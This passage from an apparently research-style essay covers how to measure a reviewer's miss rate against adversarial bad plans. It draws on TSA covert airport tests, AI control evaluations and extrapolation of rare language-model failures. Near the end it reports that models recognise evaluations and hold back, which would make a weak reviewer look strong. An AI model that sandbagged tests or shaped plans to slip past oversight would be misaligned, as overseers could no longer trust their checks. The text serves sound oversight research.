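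Selection also concentrates labelling errors. If 10 of 1,000 plans marked as flawed are actually sound, a good stand-in will rank most of those 10 near the top. Half the plans in a test using the top 20 could then be sound, and the reviewer would be right to approve them. Ebadian and colleagues found many doubtful labels among the pairs that strong models had failed. The selected plans therefore need to be rechecked, even if the labels looked reliable before selection.

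The strongest model doesn't always produce the hardest test for a given budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that wrote queries meant to draw harmful information out of a language model. One wrote more effective queries, but the other was at least ten times cheaper to run and sometimes found a better query for the same money. The researchers used a small sample to forecast which model would find the better query. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that did better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

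### Asking somebody to get a bad plan approved

In an adversarial test, a person or model designs a flaw to get past the reviewer. The test estimates the miss rate against an opponent with the same skill, time and knowledge as the tester. AI control evaluations test AI oversight this way by having a model attempt harmful actions in a controlled setting and measuring whether the oversight catches them.

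The number of attempts can change the result more than anything else. Suppose 20 testers each have up to five attempts and stop once the reviewer approves a bad plan. Four succeed on the first attempt, three on the second, two on the third, two on the fourth and one on the fifth. The 20 testers make 69 attempts in total.

- The miss rate on first attempts is 4/20, or 20%.
- The miss rate over all attempts is 12/69, or 17%.
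- The share of testers who eventually succeed is 12/20, or 60%.

An organisation needs the 60% figure if it allows resubmissions and the 20% figure if it allows only one submission. If a report gives only the 17% figure, the organisation has to guess the one it needs.

The report should also state how much time or computing each tester used, and whether testers had access to the reviewer's checklist, its past verdicts or the reviewer itself. Testers who received the reason for each rejection had an advantage that a planner may not have.

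The test should also include clean plans, because reviewers who expect an attack may reject almost everything. Results also depend on how closely the reviewer looked. When TSA compared test results, it left out passengers selected for enhanced screening, because the more detailed search catches more.

### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The main public example of tests like these is covert testing at airports. A tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a simulated weapon or explosive through a checkpoint.

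In 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had gotten banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. If the tests were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 88% to 99%.

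The inspector general, John Roth, described the tests to Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) but couldn't give the results because the government had classified them. His office had tested eight airports of different sizes and found consistent results. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, and he attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. In one test that ABC News described, an alarm went off and a screener searched the tester but still missed the fake explosive.

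The testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", so their success gives a rough minimum for what skilled smugglers could have done with the same items. If the auditors had failed every time, we would have learned little about skilled smugglers. The public record doesn't show who designed the scenarios or how much the auditors knew about screening procedures, both of which an adversarial test should report.

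TSA already knew about the failures before they leaked. Roth later told a congressional subcommittee that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

Even less information is available about later rounds. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites an unnamed source who put the failure rate above half and agreed that 80% was "in the ballpark". Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that the source also said the testers were secretaries and administrative workers. Fortune (2017) called 80% an improvement on the 95% of two years earlier. Screening may have improved, but easier scenarios could also explain the drop, and nobody has published the number of tests or what the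 testers carried.

The inspector general issued another report on covert tests in November 2025, but no failure rate from it is public. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, so the agency running the checkpoints could not correct the weakness.

It would be useful to compare these rates with those from Threat Image Projection, the routine test that shows screeners fake weapons on real X-ray images. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* lists the planted images and the covert tests as separate measures of screeners' performance. Nobody outside the government can calculate the difference between the two rates without a planted-image rate for the same airports and period.

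Planted images and covert testers test different tasks, so even a complete set of figures wouldn't make their results directly comparable. A planted image tests whether a screener recognises a weapon on the screen. The computer adds the image, so the scanner doesn't have to detect anything, and images of bags never show an object under somebody's clothes. Screeners could therefore catch 90% of planted images at a checkpoint that misses 96% of covert testers. Similarly, a reviewer could do well on planted paragraphs while the organisation fails to send some plans for review at all.

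### How familiar testers raise the score

GAO's comparison of two groups of testers is more informative than the leaked rates because both groups ran the same scenarios. Local TSA staff organised one set of tests, and teams from headquarters ran the other. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and the first half of 2018. The exact rates are classified, but in each of three six-month periods, screeners at checkpoints caught fewer items when headquarters ran the test. The differences exceeded the limit that TSA had set for reliable results.

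Checked baggage showed no such problem. This fits the explanation that checkpoint screeners recognised the local tests, since checked-baggage screeners don't usually meet the passenger. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test GAO watched but failed many headquarters tests.

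Some of the difference may have come from the test items. About 80 local teams built their own from a standard kit and whatever else they could buy, so some items were probably easier to detect than others.

An earlier comparison at forty airports had a similar result. In *How Not to Red Team*, Zenko quotes a 2016 GAO report in which screeners did worse when contractors replaced local staff as testers. Officials at seven of ten airports said they had trouble finding anonymous testers. Zenko suggests that testers who sympathise with the screeners may also accidentally give themselves away.

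Another TSA office redesigned its covert tests in 2016 to avoid these problems. It selects airports at random and makes testers wait before they return to the same airport. It tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because word spreads as soon as screeners at one checkpoint know about the test. The office decides before testing which results it will exclude, such as those from a screener who has faced the same item before, and it reports a confidence interval for each detection rate. It ran one scenario 280 times, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 6 percentage points.

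These precautions apply to plan review, although the detection rates do not. Reviewers can recognise a colleague's writing style or notice that odd plans arrive whenever a particular team is testing, so someone outside the review team should write the adversarial plans.

### From a small test to many attempts

A planner may choose among far more plans than a tester can get reviewed. Jones and colleagues developed a way to extrapolate from a small test, using the probability that a language model gives a particular unwanted response to a query. For plan review, the corresponding quantity is the pass probability p of a bad plan.

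Let Q(n) be the pass probability that only one bad plan in n exceeds. A planner that has n bad plans, and knows which is most likely to pass, can expect its best one to have a pass probability of roughly Q(n). The tester estimates it as follows:

1. Have the reviewer judge each flawed plan many times, and record the share of approvals as p.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
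3. For the plans with the highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of plans that score above ψ: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S = 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. The line is correct for one of these, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores.

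Suppose a test of 1,000 flawed plans finds that one in 100 has a pass probability above 1% and one in 1,000 has one above 5%. The scores at those points are −1.53 and −1.10, which give a ≈ −5.35 and b ≈ −12.8. (A real fit would use more than two points.)

| Bad plans to choose from (n) | Pass probability of the best one, Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 5% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 14% |
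| 100,000 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 44% |

The average miss rate in this test is at most about 1%, but if a planner has 100,000 bad plans and submits the one most likely to get past reviewers, the forecast chance of approval is more than one in four.

The forecasts are rough. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For specific harmful outputs, most of which were very unlikely, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). They were too low 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured each probability by sampling many responses, which is closer to reviewing a plan many times, and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

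*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates a related quantity, the chance that at least one of n new queries is riskier than some threshold. If a share F of cases lies at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. In the example, 99.9% of flawed plans have a pass probability of 5% or less, so 1,000 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above 5%. The paper tested its method on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the set to forecast the rest. If paraphrases of the same query fell on both sides of that split, many of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of ones used to make the forecast.

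Tail fitting suits AI reviewers better than people, since a person who has read a plan once can't judge it afresh a hundred times. It also needs pass probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. All-or-nothing results like Astra's in Liu and Yang's audits leave no gradual tail to fit, and the score is infinite when that probability is 1.

### When a new kind of flaw appears

The extrapolation assumes that the planner's bad plans come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose one bad plan in 100,000 contains an unfamiliar kind of flaw that passes 95% of the time. A test of 1,000 plans has only a 1% chance of including such a plan, so the tester would almost certainly fit the same line as before. If the planner has 100,000 bad plans, the forecast pass rate for the best one is 28%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one passes 95% of the time. With a million, the planner will almost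 certainly have one, but the forecast is only 44%.

A change in the review can open such a gap even if planners stay the same. In July 2025, American airports stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes. The inspector general's audit later found that the scanners could not effectively screen footwear, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). A forecast based on tests with shoes off would not have accounted for this weakness. An organisation needs new tests when it drops a step from its plan review or gives the reviewer a new tool.

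Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes or when opponents adapt, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as their tests. They suggest updating forecasts during use, which would let the developer notice when new cases stop fitting the line. For plan review, that would mean adding newly discovered bad approvals to the test set and refitting the tail.

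### What a clean result shows

As with planted flaws, if a reviewer catches 59 independent attempts in a row, its miss rate against the tester who made them is below 5% with 95% confidence. This result doesn't limit the miss rate against a planner that is more skilled, knows more about the reviewer or has more time.

The order of the results gives some idea of how loose the limit is. If a tester succeeds in none of the first 50 attempts, one of the next 50 and four of the last 50, the overall miss rate is 3.3%. But the rate over the last 50 is 8%, and the tester seems to have still been learning when the test ended. A planner that continued from there might succeed much more often. A clean result after a long stretch in which testers ran out of ideas is more reassuring, though only about testers like them.

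Using an AI model as the tester reduces the gap in skill, but the model may not use its full ability. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response. They also note that standard alignment evaluations have failed to distinguish production models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Those evaluations looked for misalignment and did not use models to test a reviewer, but a model that can recognise one kind of test may recognise the other and hold back, which would make a weak reviewer look strong.

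The organisation can check whether the model is able and trying to find weaknesses by first giving it a reviewer with a deliberately built-in weakness. If the model doesn't find that weakness, its failure to get past the real reviewer is little evidence that the reviewer is reliable. If it does, it was capable and trying on that occasion, but it could still hold back on another. As a separate check, skilled people should also attack the real reviewer, and the report should give the best tester's result as well as the average.

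A tester can try hard to find a weakness and still miss it. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate searches for rare failures sometimes explore the wrong kinds of input, or stop at a moderately good solution instead of the best one.

### When the worst case is the wrong figure

An adversarial miss rate can also greatly overstate the risk. TSA made this objection in *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008), which described its covert tests as a way to find vulnerabilities and "not a test of how good our officers are". The distinction is sound, though the agency had an obvious interest in making it. A passenger who forgets about a knife in a bag hasn't tried to hide it, so the miss rate from covert tests doesn't apply. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a deliberate search can find failures so rare that they would never occur in ordinary use.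 A flaw that took a tester a month to design may never appear in the drafts of a planner that isn't looking for the reviewer's errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted plans are bad, and the reviewer's miss rate is 18% on ordinary bad plans and 90% on adversarial ones. If the planner isn't selecting for approval, the organisation should expect the reviewer to approve 9 bad plans. Using the adversarial rate would give 45.

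A few adversarial plans can still raise the overall miss rate substantially. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 plans are deliberate attempts to get something bad approved, and 5% of the other 990 are bad. The reviewer approves about 9 of the roughly 50 ordinary bad plans and 9 of the 10 deliberate ones. Half of the bad approvals come from 1% of the plans, and the overall miss rate is about 30%. Choosing the right rate therefore requires an estimate of how many plans are adversarial, which a test of the reviewer can't provide.

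Many planners will fall between these cases. A planner that writes ten drafts and ranks them with a model similar to the reviewer is selecting plans the reviewer is likely to approve, even if nobody intends to deceive the reviewer. The tester can copy this process by ranking ten flawed drafts per task with the same model. The resulting miss rate will be closer to the organisation's actual miss rate than either the ordinary or the adversarial rate.
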